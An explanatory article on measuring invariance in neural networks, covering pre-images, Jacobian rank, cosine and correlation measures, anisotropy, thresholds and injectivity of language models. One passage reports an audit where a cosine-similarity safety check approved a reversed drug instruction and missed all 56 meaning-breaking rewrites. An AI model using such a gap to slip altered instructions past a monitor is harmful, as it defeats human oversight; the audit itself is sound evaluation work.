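# Measuring whether inputs a model treats as equivalent really are: feature similarity, structural similarity and the limits of activation similarity

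## What it means for a model to treat two inputs as the same

A neural network is a function, learned from data, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Most networks discard some of the information in the input. A network that recognises handwritten digits should discard the thickness of the pen, but one that processes prescriptions should keep the dose. Research on *invariance* studies which differences between inputs a trained network discards and whether those differences matter for its task. This is important in practice because many software systems compare two texts or images by comparing the numbers a network computes from them, and take a close match as evidence that the originals are equivalent.

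### Layers, activations and pre-images

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. In their survey of ways to compare networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, with f⁽¹⁾ the first layer and f⁽ᴸ⁾ the last. An input's *activation* at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. Many papers call this a *representation* instead. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its last layer gives each category a score, and the predicted class is the category with the highest score.

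A model is *invariant* to a change of input, at a given layer, if the change leaves the activation there the same within a stated tolerance. The *pre-image* of an activation or output is the set of all inputs that the model maps to it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define three such sets for any input x: the inputs that share its activation at layer i, the inputs that share all its final scores, and the inputs that share its predicted class. Each lies inside the next:

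same activation at layer i ⊆ same final scores ⊆ same predicted class

This holds because every later layer computes only from the activation, so two inputs with the same activation at layer i also have the same activations at every later layer and the same output. The reverse inclusions do not hold, since two photographs can both be classified as "dog" with quite different scores. Even the middle set can be surprisingly varied. Jacobsen and colleagues built images that look like different objects but receive exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

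The nesting holds for exact matches but can fail for matches within a tolerance, because later layers may magnify a small difference in activation, and a pair on opposite sides of a decision threshold gets different labels.

### A worked example

Take a layer that receives three numbers and produces two:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃)

It sends both (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 2) to (4, 2), so their activations are identical. The cosine similarity of the two inputs is only 8/√(14 × 20), or about 0.48. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The pre-image of (4, 2) is a whole line of inputs, (t, 4 − t, 2) for every value of t.

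The model then adds its two activation values to get a final score, and predicts "high" whenever the score exceeds 5. Both inputs score 6, and so does (1, 2, 3), although its activation is different, at (3, 3). The input (5, 5, 5) scores 15, so it shares only the label "high" with the others. The inputs that share the first two inputs' activation therefore form a line. This line lies inside the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6, which contains all inputs with the same score, and the plane lies inside the half of space where the sum is greater than 5, which contains all inputs with the same label.

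Whether f makes a mistake here depends on what the numbers represent. If x₁ and x₂ are the takings from two tills and the task is to report the day's income, dropping the split between them is correct because it is irrelevant. If they are doses of two different drugs, f treats two different prescriptions as the same. The activations are identical in both cases, so inspecting them cannot show whether f has made a mistake.

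### Counting the directions that make no difference

Calculus can be used to count the independent small changes to an input that leave a layer's output the same. The *Jacobian* of a function with d inputs and m outputs is a table with m rows and d columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For the example above, its rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its *rank*, r, is the number of independent directions in which the output can move, here 2. The remaining d − r independent directions in the input space leave the output unchanged to first order. In the example, 3 − 2 = 1, and that one direction is (1, −1, 0), which means raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount. Three steps in the opposite direction lead from (3, 1, 2) to (0, 4, 2).

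In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply the count to networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. They call d − r the local metamer dimension. A *model metamer* is an input made to match another input's activation. Since r cannot exceed the number of outputs, a layer that reduces 1,000 numbers to 100 has at least 900 invisible directions at every input where the Jacobian exists. Xu and colleagues note that common components such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, add more invisible directions because their slope is zero wherever their input is negative.

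The value d − r is guaranteed to be the dimension of the pre-image around a point only if the rank is constant near that point. The constant rank theorem requires this condition. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) applies the theorem to a network's parameters to show that, near a suitable setting, the parameter values that leave the outputs unchanged form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank. Without the condition, the formula can fail. For example, the Jacobian of x₁² + x₂² is zero at the origin, so d − r is 2 there, but only the origin gives the output 0, so the pre-image has dimension 0.

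Moving along an invisible direction also preserves the output only locally. For the function x₂ + ½x₁², the invisible direction at (0, 2) is along x₁, but a full unit step that way leads to (1, 2) and raises the output from 2 to 2.5. The output stays at 2 if the step follows a parabola to (1, 1.5) instead. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through a toy network whose equivalent inputs also lie on a parabola. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) follows such curves by finding a new invisible direction at each point, and *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) extends the method to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The method still explores only one connected piece of the pre-image. For example, the function x² gives the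 same output for 2 and −2, but d − r is zero at both points, so no path of equivalent inputs joins them.

When outputs within some tolerance count as the same, d − r can understate how much a model ignores. The rank counts a direction in which the output changes by 0.001 per unit step the same as one in which it changes by 1,000, even though a move of up to ten units in the first direction would keep the output within a tolerance of 0.01.

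Any claim that a language model is invariant to a change of wording has to state how close the activations must be to count as the same. Text is discrete, so there are no infinitesimal steps from one prompt to another, and exact invariance is practically absent. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no exact match. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. Two prompts' activations can still be so close that the difference has no practical effect on whatever uses them downstream.

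### The judge and the four cases

Something outside the model, here called the *judge*, has to decide whether two inputs are equivalent. The judge can be a person, a second model or a known rule. Jacobsen and colleagues call it an oracle and use it to define an *invariance-based adversarial example*, which is an input x\* that differs from x and lies in its pre-image (at a layer, at the final scores or at the predicted class), but that the oracle assigns to a different class. They call a change *semantic* if it alters the class the oracle assigns, and a *nuisance* if it doesn't.

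A formula for distance between inputs cannot, in general, replace the judge, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If a distance always placed inputs of the same true class closer together than inputs of different classes, the nearest labelled neighbour of any new input would give its class, so building such a distance is as hard as solving the original task. Their oracle can also answer that an input has no valid label, which is useful when a search produces images that don't resemble anything.

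Setting the model's treatment of a pair against the judge's gives four cases.

| | Judge: equivalent | Judge: different |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: same** | Appropriate invariance | Over-invariance |
| **Model: different** | Over-sensitivity | Appropriate sensitivity |

*Over-invariance* is invariance to a change that matters for the task or to the judge. *Over-sensitivity* is a change in activation or output in response to a difference that does not matter. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) draws the same contrast, using the terms "overly stable" and "overly sensitive". Its example of an overly stable system is one that fails to distinguish a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 from one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

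Both errors occur in recent systems. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) rephrased problems for language-model agents without changing their meaning, for example by reordering the facts or swapping academic for business language. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, gave invariant responses 79.6% of the time, so about one in five of its responses were over-sensitive. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safety check that compares the activations of an instruction and its rewrite and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. When "Withhold the study drug" was rewritten as "administer the study drug", the pair scored 0.96. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, though the test sets were small and covered a single deployed system. Other networks did better. When Frias held word overlap equal, the strongest two of nine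 configurations scored a paraphrase above a reversal in roughly 79 to 90% of comparisons.

The cells describe pairs, so one input can land in different cells depending on its partner. Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten 3 as an 8. That input is a case of over-sensitivity when paired with a correctly labelled 3, and of over-invariance when paired with a correctly labelled 8. Any ordinary misclassification therefore provides an invariance-based adversarial example at the level of predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring x\* to lie within a fixed distance of x. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 to human eyes, but over-invariant models still predict 3. The unbounded definition of Jacobsen and colleagues remains informative for internal activations, because matching an activation is a much stricter requirement than matching a label.

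A test that covers only one column of the table can favor the wrong model. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained networks to find minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect every node in a graph. Attaching extra material to a graph through a single edge provably changes none of the original answers, and an exact algorithm confirms when attaching it through two edges does change one. Training for invariance cut the share of pairs with a wrongly changed prediction from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, at nearly the same accuracy. A network that ignored all added material would score perfectly on this measure. But the training also cut the share of answer-changing attachments to which the network responded, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

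### Features and structure

Inputs can have similar features without having similar structure, and vice versa. *Feature similarity* is how alike inputs are in the values of their parts, such as pixels, words or the attributes of a graph's nodes. *Structural similarity* is how alike they are in the arrangement of those parts, such as word order, local image pattern or a graph's edges. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical word counts, but the difference in word order changes who bites whom.

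Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested pairs of this kind on four older models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with its passive form and with a version that swaps the two people. The passive keeps the meaning but changes the sentence pattern, and human raters judged it closer to the original. In all four models, however, the swapped version had the closer activation. Because that version has the same pattern as the original but reverses the event, structural similarity cannot replace the judge any more than word counts can.

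However, a model can still represent the distinction between two inputs whose whole activations are highly similar. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from an activation, to three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The probes recovered who acted on whom from the full activation with near-perfect accuracy. Information can be present in an activation but have very little effect on the overall cosine similarity.

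Researchers therefore start by choosing a layer and a tolerance. They then collect pairs of inputs, either by making changes with a known effect on meaning or by searching for inputs with matching activations. They score each pair separately for feature similarity and structural similarity, and compare those scores with the scores of unrelated pairs. The judge decides which pairs are equivalent without seeing the activations. Finally, the researchers count the pairs in each of the four cells and check whether the model's outputs match wherever its activations do.

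## Deciding when two activations count as the same

To claim that a model gives two inputs the same activation, a researcher has to decide which layer to read, how to handle activations at many positions, how to measure the distance between two activations, and how small that distance must be to count as a match. Changing any of these decisions can turn a match into a mismatch.

### Which numbers to compare

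A match at one layer is not evidence of a match at earlier layers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made artificial images and sounds whose activations at one layer closely matched those of natural ones. The match carried forward to later layers, but activations at earlier layers generally differed.

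In language models, distances also depend on depth because the scale of activations changes. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differ in a single token, such as "their" and "there", in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The average distance between their activations stayed small through most of the network and grew only in the last few layers. This growth may reflect longer activations rather than better separation of the words. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found that the length of an activation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, grows with depth in Llama and Qwen models, often sharply near the end. Doubling every number in two activations doubles the distance between them, so a fixed cut-off is stricter at a late layer than at an early one.

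Language models compute a separate activation for every token. Most current models process tokens from left to right, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from this activation, so many researchers compare prompts by it. Others average the activations over all positions, called *mean-pooling*. Averaging adds its own invariance, because the values 1 and 3 at two positions have the same mean as 2 and 2. A match between pooled activations can therefore come from the pooling rather than the network. Feather and colleagues avoided this by matching every value at every position of the layer.

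### Measures of distance

Let x be the activation of a reference input, y the activation it is compared with, and ‖x‖ the length of x. Three common measures are:

relative error = ‖x − y‖ / ‖x‖

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB) = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖x − y‖²)

cosine = (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The *Pearson correlation* of two activations is their cosine similarity after subtracting each activation's mean from its entries. The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the entries' ranks, so it depends only on the order of the entries by size within each activation.

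The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is −20 log₁₀ of the relative error, so an error of 0.1 is 20 dB and an error of 0.01 is 40 dB. A small relative error also guarantees a high cosine. If the error is at most 0.1, y lies within a sphere of radius 0.1‖x‖ around x. The angle between x and y is largest when the line from the origin through y just touches the sphere, which gives an angle whose sine is 0.1. The cosine is therefore at least √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995.

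A high cosine does not guarantee a small relative error. The table compares four activations with the reference (1, 2, 3, 4).

| Activation | Relative error | Signal-to-noise | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.018 | 34.8 dB | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| (2, 4, 6, 8) | 1 | 0 dB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 12, 13, 14) | 3.65 | −11.2 dB | 0.946 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3, 100) | 17.5 | −24.9 dB | 0.755 | 0.785 | 1 |

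Cosine ignores length, Pearson correlation also ignores a constant added to every entry, and Spearman correlation ignores everything except order. Whether the ignored differences matter depends on how later computation uses the activation. Many transformers rescale activations before further computation, which removes much of the effect of length. But a model that predicts "high" when the entries sum to more than 5 gives (1, 1) and (10, 10) different labels, although their cosine is 1.

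### When unrelated inputs look alike

Cosine can also be high because all activations in a layer have something in common. The cosine of (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If every input to the model produces a first entry of 100, that entry carries no information about the input. Without it, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

Most of the other measures fail here too. The relative error is only 0.014, or 37 dB, because the shared entry makes the reference activation long. The Pearson correlation is 0.9998 because it subtracts each activation's average over its entries, whereas each entry's average over inputs is what needs to be subtracted. Spearman correlation is less affected by a single huge entry and falls to 0.5.

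Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that mean-pooling over all tokens in left-to-right language models gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. One token at the start of the input had such a large activation that it dominated the average whatever the word was. Leaving that position out of the average fixed the problem.

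The choice of activation matters as much in other kinds of network. Mamba is a language model that processes text by updating a running summary, called its state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found that the raw states of a small Mamba model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 across unrelated sentences. A classifier trained on these states to detect ungrammatical sentences gave all 1,043 test sentences the same label. Averaging the model's outputs over tokens instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences, but 0.9966 on the 1,500 sentence pairs of a standard benchmark. These two figures are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to measure the baseline on the same kind of inputs as the test.

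Cosine can still rank pairs usefully when the baseline is high. In the same benchmark, mean-pooled activations from RoBERTa, an older transformer, had an average cosine of 0.984, yet ranking the pairs by cosine agreed fairly well with human ratings of similarity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.650. The absolute values were not informative, however. In a network like this, a fixed threshold of 0.60, like that of the safety check Frias audited, would accept almost any pair.

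Researchers call this uneven spread of activations *anisotropy*. The simplest remedy is *centring*, subtracting the average activation over many inputs. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews evidence that this works for embeddings (the lists of numbers a model stores for each token in its vocabulary) because they spread almost evenly around a centre that has shifted away from the origin. Centring can also have a large effect on activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and found that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model.

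The average has to come from a large and varied set of inputs. If two different activations are centred on their own average, their cosine is always −1, because they lie in opposite directions from their midpoint. For example, centring (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) this way gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5).

Centring removes a constant but leaves directions that vary far more than others. Suppose that after centring, the first entry typically varies by 10 and the second by 0.1. The activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998 even though they disagree completely on the second entry. *Whitening* rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally. Here it gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. When entries vary together, whitening uses their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how each pair of entries varies jointly:

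whitened cosine = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x · yᵀΣ⁻¹y)

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates Σ separately for each layer from 600 activations and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer activations than diagonal entries, so some addition of this kind is then necessary. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening reduced the average cosine of random pairs to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models tested.

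A method between centring and whitening subtracts the average and then removes the few directions of greatest variation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces it to Mu and Viswanath in 2018. *Kronecker Embeddings* also compared the anisotropy of six recent large models and found about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model, so a similarity threshold that suits one model may be meaningless for another.

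These corrections also change what the researcher is measuring. The model's later layers receive the original activation, not the whitened one. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including one that hardly varies, even if the model barely uses it. A corrected cosine is a good measure of what a pair shares beyond what all pairs share, but a poor guide to whether the next layer will respond differently to the two activations.

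### Setting the threshold

The tolerance should be larger than the differences that arise when the same input goes through the same model twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which can change with the number of prompts processed at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect by running identical prompts in batches of different sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the median relative error at the last prompt token was 0.013 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.010 for Qwen3-8B and 0.005 for Gemma-3-4B. A tolerance of 0.005 would therefore class two runs of the same prompt as different for more than half of the prompts in Llama. With float16, which keeps three more binary digits, the errors for Llama and Qwen were about eight times smaller. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of those two models' activations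 were identical to the last bit.

Sometimes the data show a clear place for a threshold. Khatri also needed to detect when two runs of a model had started generating different text. At an early layer, the relative errors fell into two groups, one around 0.003 from rounding and one around 1 from different tokens, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them. The divergence rates estimated with this threshold differed from those in the generated tokens by an average of 0.95 percentage points.

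Inputs that differ by degrees, such as paraphrases, may leave no such gap. Researchers can then compare a score with a *null distribution*, the scores of unrelated pairs of inputs. A cosine of 0.99 suggests similarity if unrelated pairs score around 0.2, but not if they also score 0.99. In Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment, pairs of synonyms scored 0.689 at one layer of Phi-3-mini. That might pass for moderate similarity, but it was below the centre of the null distribution, 0.805. In the Mamba model that Wagh and Singh tested, the cosines of unrelated sentences averaged 0.9999 with a standard deviation of only 0.000044, so even a perfect score of 1 would be only a few standard deviations above the average.

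Feather and colleagues built their null distribution from one million random pairs of training images or sounds. They accepted an artificial input as a match only if it met two conditions:

1. Its activations had to match those of the natural input better than random pairs did, on the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared Pearson correlation and the Spearman correlation. Failing on any one of the three was enough for rejection.
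2. The model had to make the same decision about both inputs, such as choosing the same one of 16 object categories. For models that did not classify anything, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top.

Using three measures guards against the failures in the table above. For example, an activation with the right pattern but ten times the right length would have perfect correlations but a signal-to-noise ratio of −19 dB. In one variant of the experiment, which also pushed the images to look smooth, only 2 of 400 images made for an early layer met the conditions.

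However, neither condition requires the activations to be nearly equal. If no random pair has a correlation above 0.6, a pair with 0.7 passes the first condition on that measure, and two quite different activations can pass the second by leading to the same decision. Feather and colleagues' matches were generally much closer, with correlations near 1, and very few inputs passed the first condition but failed the second. Poor matching is therefore unlikely to explain their main result, that people often could not recognise inputs matched at late layers.

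A null distribution also has to account for any searching the researcher did. Suppose unrelated pairs exceed a threshold 5% of the time at each of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, an unrelated pair would exceed it in at least one layer 81% of the time, so reporting only the best layer would make most unrelated pairs look like matches. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this when comparing whole models. It randomly shuffles which input's activation in one model goes with which in the other, repeats the entire search for the best pair of layers, and records the highest score. Doing this 500 times gives a null distribution for the best score. The same method works for pairs of inputs if the researcher shuffles which inputs are paired.

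*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the shuffled scores to rescale the measure so that zero marks the threshold for similarity above chance and the maximum is unchanged. For a raw score s, a threshold τ and a maximum of 1, a simple rescaling that does this is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). A raw score of 0.99 then becomes 0.5 when τ is 0.98, but 0.9875 when τ is 0.20.

Comparing two inputs with random null pairs can only show that they are more alike than unrelated inputs. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" would easily pass this test, since they share a topic and most of their words. Null pairs on the same topic and of similar length make the test stricter.

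### Why exact equality is the wrong test for language models

A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different prompts almost surely never produce exactly equal activations at the last token, so a useful test of whether two activations are the same needs a tolerance. The theorem applies to transformers that read from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be *real-analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. The smooth functions in most current language models qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. The model's parameters must start at random values from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the model's error) with step sizes between 0 and 1.

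The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single θ that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at the last position, some θ passes that position's embedding through. If they differ only earlier, some θ makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. The set of parameters that make s and s′ collide therefore has no volume, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, neither does the set that makes at least one pair collide. A random starting point misses this set with probability one. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with positive volume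 into a set with none, so training also misses it with probability one.

The theorem does not give a minimum distance between activations. For example, a model with one parameter θ might give two prompts the activations θ and θ². These are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 1, which almost surely doesn't happen when θ is drawn at random. But if θ is 1.001, the activations are 1.001 and 1.002001, only about 0.001 apart.

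Von Strauss proved a version of the result for each layer separately and argued that it also covers Adam, a more common training method, as long as training does not use low-precision arithmetic or clipping. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from activations to the model's next-token probabilities.

Collision tests on real models agree with the theorem. Besides Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues measured the closest pairs of activations in Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. These pairs were 0.002 to 0.029 apart at the first layer and 1.274 to 9.020 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B this made more than 343 billion pairs, and none collided.

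Prompts that call for the same answer also produced distinct activations. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", all of which led to the prediction "dog". The closest two activations at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were still 6.227 apart. In ordinary text, the closest pairs they found were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

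These tests counted two activations as a collision only if every entry agreed to within about one part in 100,000, a tolerance roughly a thousand times finer than the rounding differences Khatri measured in bfloat16. Activations from the same prompt run in two different batches would usually not count as a collision under this definition.

Whether two activations count as the same depends on the tolerance. Von Strauss counted the pairs of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activations were within 0.000001, 0.0001 or 0.01 of each other. Near-collisions appeared only at the loosest tolerance and only in early layers, with none left by the middle of the network. Part of this pattern may again be due to scale, because activations are longer in later layers. Dividing distances by the average length of an activation removes that effect. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch,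 about one prompt in a hundred had a neighbour within 0.2 times the average activation length, and that proportion barely changed during training.

Rounding activations can create exact collisions. If the closest two activations are a distance m apart, they stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding d entries to multiples of a step δ moves an activation by at most δ√d/2, so collisions are impossible if δ is less than m/√d. With 4,096 entries and a smallest distance of 0.62, a step below 0.0097 guarantees no collisions. When von Strauss rounded activations to 8 bits, no prompts collided, but rounding to 4 bits, which leaves at most 16 values per entry, made 1,713 pairs identical. Rounding a model's parameters is less likely to cause collisions, because the activations can still take many finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit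 parameters.

Unusual prompts can also produce nearly identical activations without any deliberate rounding. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) asked Gemma 7B, an older model, to count the ones in a long string of ones, and compared its activations with those for a string with one more. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the computer could represent. The paper also proved that, if information about position fades with distance, the activations for a prompt and for the same prompt with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer. In a related copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. These tiny differences are compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, which rules out a distance of exactly zero but allows any larger distance. Nikolaou and colleagues' collision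 tests sampled ordinary text and code, where long repetitions are rare.

Whether a language model treats two prompts as the same depends on a chosen tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on what the activation is used for. A search engine that retrieves similar documents can ignore differences that would change a model's next word. No tolerance guarantees identical behavior, because in Khatri's tests just changing the batch size under bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts.

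## Testing changes chosen in advance

The most direct test of invariance changes an input in ways whose correct effect the researcher already knows. The researcher first makes a change that should not matter to the task, such as rewording a question, and measures how far the activation moves. The researcher then makes a change that should matter, such as asking about something else, and measures again. In a layer with appropriate invariance, the activation moves little after the first change and much more after the second.

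### Why harmless changes are not enough

A function that gives every input the activation (0, 0) is useless, but it passes any test that uses only harmless changes. A good test therefore also checks for *selectivity*, which means giving different activations to inputs that differ in ways that matter.

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Lee and colleagues (2009) gave an early test of whether single units, the individual entries of an activation, are selective as well as invariant. A unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold. Its global firing rate is how often it fires on inputs in general, and its local firing rate is how often it fires on altered versions of the inputs that activate it most strongly. The ratio of the local rate to the global rate is high only if the unit is both invariant and selective. For example, a unit that fires on 60% of the rotated versions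 of the images that activate it most strongly, but on 1% of all images, has a ratio of 60. A unit that always fires has a ratio of 1.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, used a similar ratio for pairs of inputs. They divided the average similarity of pairs that should match by the average similarity of all pairs. Their inputs were frames from sports videos, and two frames counted as a pair that should match if they were at most five frames apart, during which an athlete might move or turn. They measured similarity with the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in two activations. In VGG-16, an older image-recognition model, the ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, the last layer before the classifier.

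Part of this apparent invariance came from objects other than the athletes. Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, a method that splits a dot product into contributions and traces each one back, layer by layer, to a pair of image regions. For a diver, the contributions came from matching parts of the rotating body, as they should. But for a soccer player taking a corner kick, a sizable share came from the corner flag, which did not move, and for a golfer, some came from a small red object in the grass.

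For example, suppose an activation has one entry for the player and one for the flag, and two frames have activations (2, 3) and (0, 3). Their dot product is 9, all of it from the flag. Frames from other videos do not contain the flag, so they have low similarity to these two and make the ratio look good. A stricter comparison would use frames with the same background and a different athlete or action.

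### Equivariance

An activation can change a lot without losing any information. A row of three pixels, (1, 2, 5), has the mirror image (5, 2, 1). A layer that doubles every pixel produces (2, 4, 10) and (10, 4, 2), which are far apart even though one is the mirror image of the other. A layer that adds up the pixels produces 8 for both rows, so it is invariant to mirroring but loses the order of the pixels.

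The doubling layer is *equivariant* to mirroring, which means that transforming the input transforms the activation in a corresponding way:

f(gx) = g f(x)

Here g is a transformation, such as a rotation or mirroring, and gx is the transformed input. Invariance is the special case in which transforming the input leaves the activation unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x).

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant and How Should We Measure This?*, turned this definition into a family of scores. For a set of inputs D, a set of transformations G and a distance m, the score is the average deviation from equivariance:

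E(f, G) = (1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x))

The term f̂(x) is the average of f over the versions of x that should produce the same output. In a test of invariance, that means all the versions, so the score is the average distance of their outputs from the mean output, and zero means perfect invariance.

For internal activations, Kvinge and colleagues divide the score by the average distance between the activations of different inputs. Suppose the activation is a single number, and two orientations of an image produce 4 and 6. Each is 1 away from their mean of 5. If the activations of different images are 10 apart on average, the result is 0.1, but if they are only 2 apart, it is 0.5. A constant function gives 0/0, which is undefined, so it isn't counted as perfectly invariant.

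Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary image networks, and networks with rotation equivariance built in, on handwritten digits rotated in steps of 45°. Three of their findings affect how to read any invariance score:

- The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. By Euclidean distance, the networks with built-in equivariance had more invariant activations than the ordinary ones. By cosine similarity, they had less invariant ones.
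- Invariance can come from insensitivity. Networks with random, untrained weights made more invariant predictions than the trained networks did, probably because they respond little to any input. After division by the distance between different inputs, their internal activations were the least invariant.
- Invariant predictions do not require equivariant layers. Training on rotated images made the ordinary networks' late activations and predictions more invariant, but no layer became more equivariant beyond a small jump at the start of training.

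### Separating lost from rearranged information

To measure the equivariance of an internal layer, Kvinge and colleagues had to specify how the activation should change. They assumed that each channel, the grid of values that one filter computes across the image, would rotate with the image. A network that preserved the same information in another arrangement could therefore score poorly.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, remove this assumption. They count a layer as equivariant to a transformation T if any fixed matrix M approximately converts the old activations into the new ones, so that f(T(x)) ≈ M f(x). The layer is invariant if M is close to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The calculation has four steps:

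1. Run a batch of images and their transformed versions through the layer. Arrange each set of activations in a table with one row per image position and one column for each combination of image and channel.
2. Compress each table to the directions that account for 99% of its variation, which reduces noise.
3. Find a weighted combination of the original rows and a weighted combination of the transformed rows that correlate as strongly as possible. Then find further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This procedure is called *canonical correlation analysis*.
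4. Average the results over the pairs. If pair i has correlation ρᵢ and weights wᵢ and vᵢ, the scores are:

equivariance = average of ρᵢ

invariance = average of ρᵢ × |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

Suppose a transformation swaps the values at two positions and adds noise, so that the moved values have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the originals. The equivariance score is the mean of these correlations, 0.85. One pair of best weights is (1, 0) for the original and (0, 1) for the transformed version, and the other pair is the reverse. The cosine within each pair is 0, so the invariance score is 0. The information is still there but has moved. With the same noise and no swap, both scores would be 0.85. If the transformation had replaced the values with random ones, both scores would be near 0.

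The invariance score can be unstable when correlations are equal. If both correlations in the example were 0.9 and the two positions varied equally, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) would fit just as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing them would change the invariance score from 0 to 0.9, even though the values had still swapped places.

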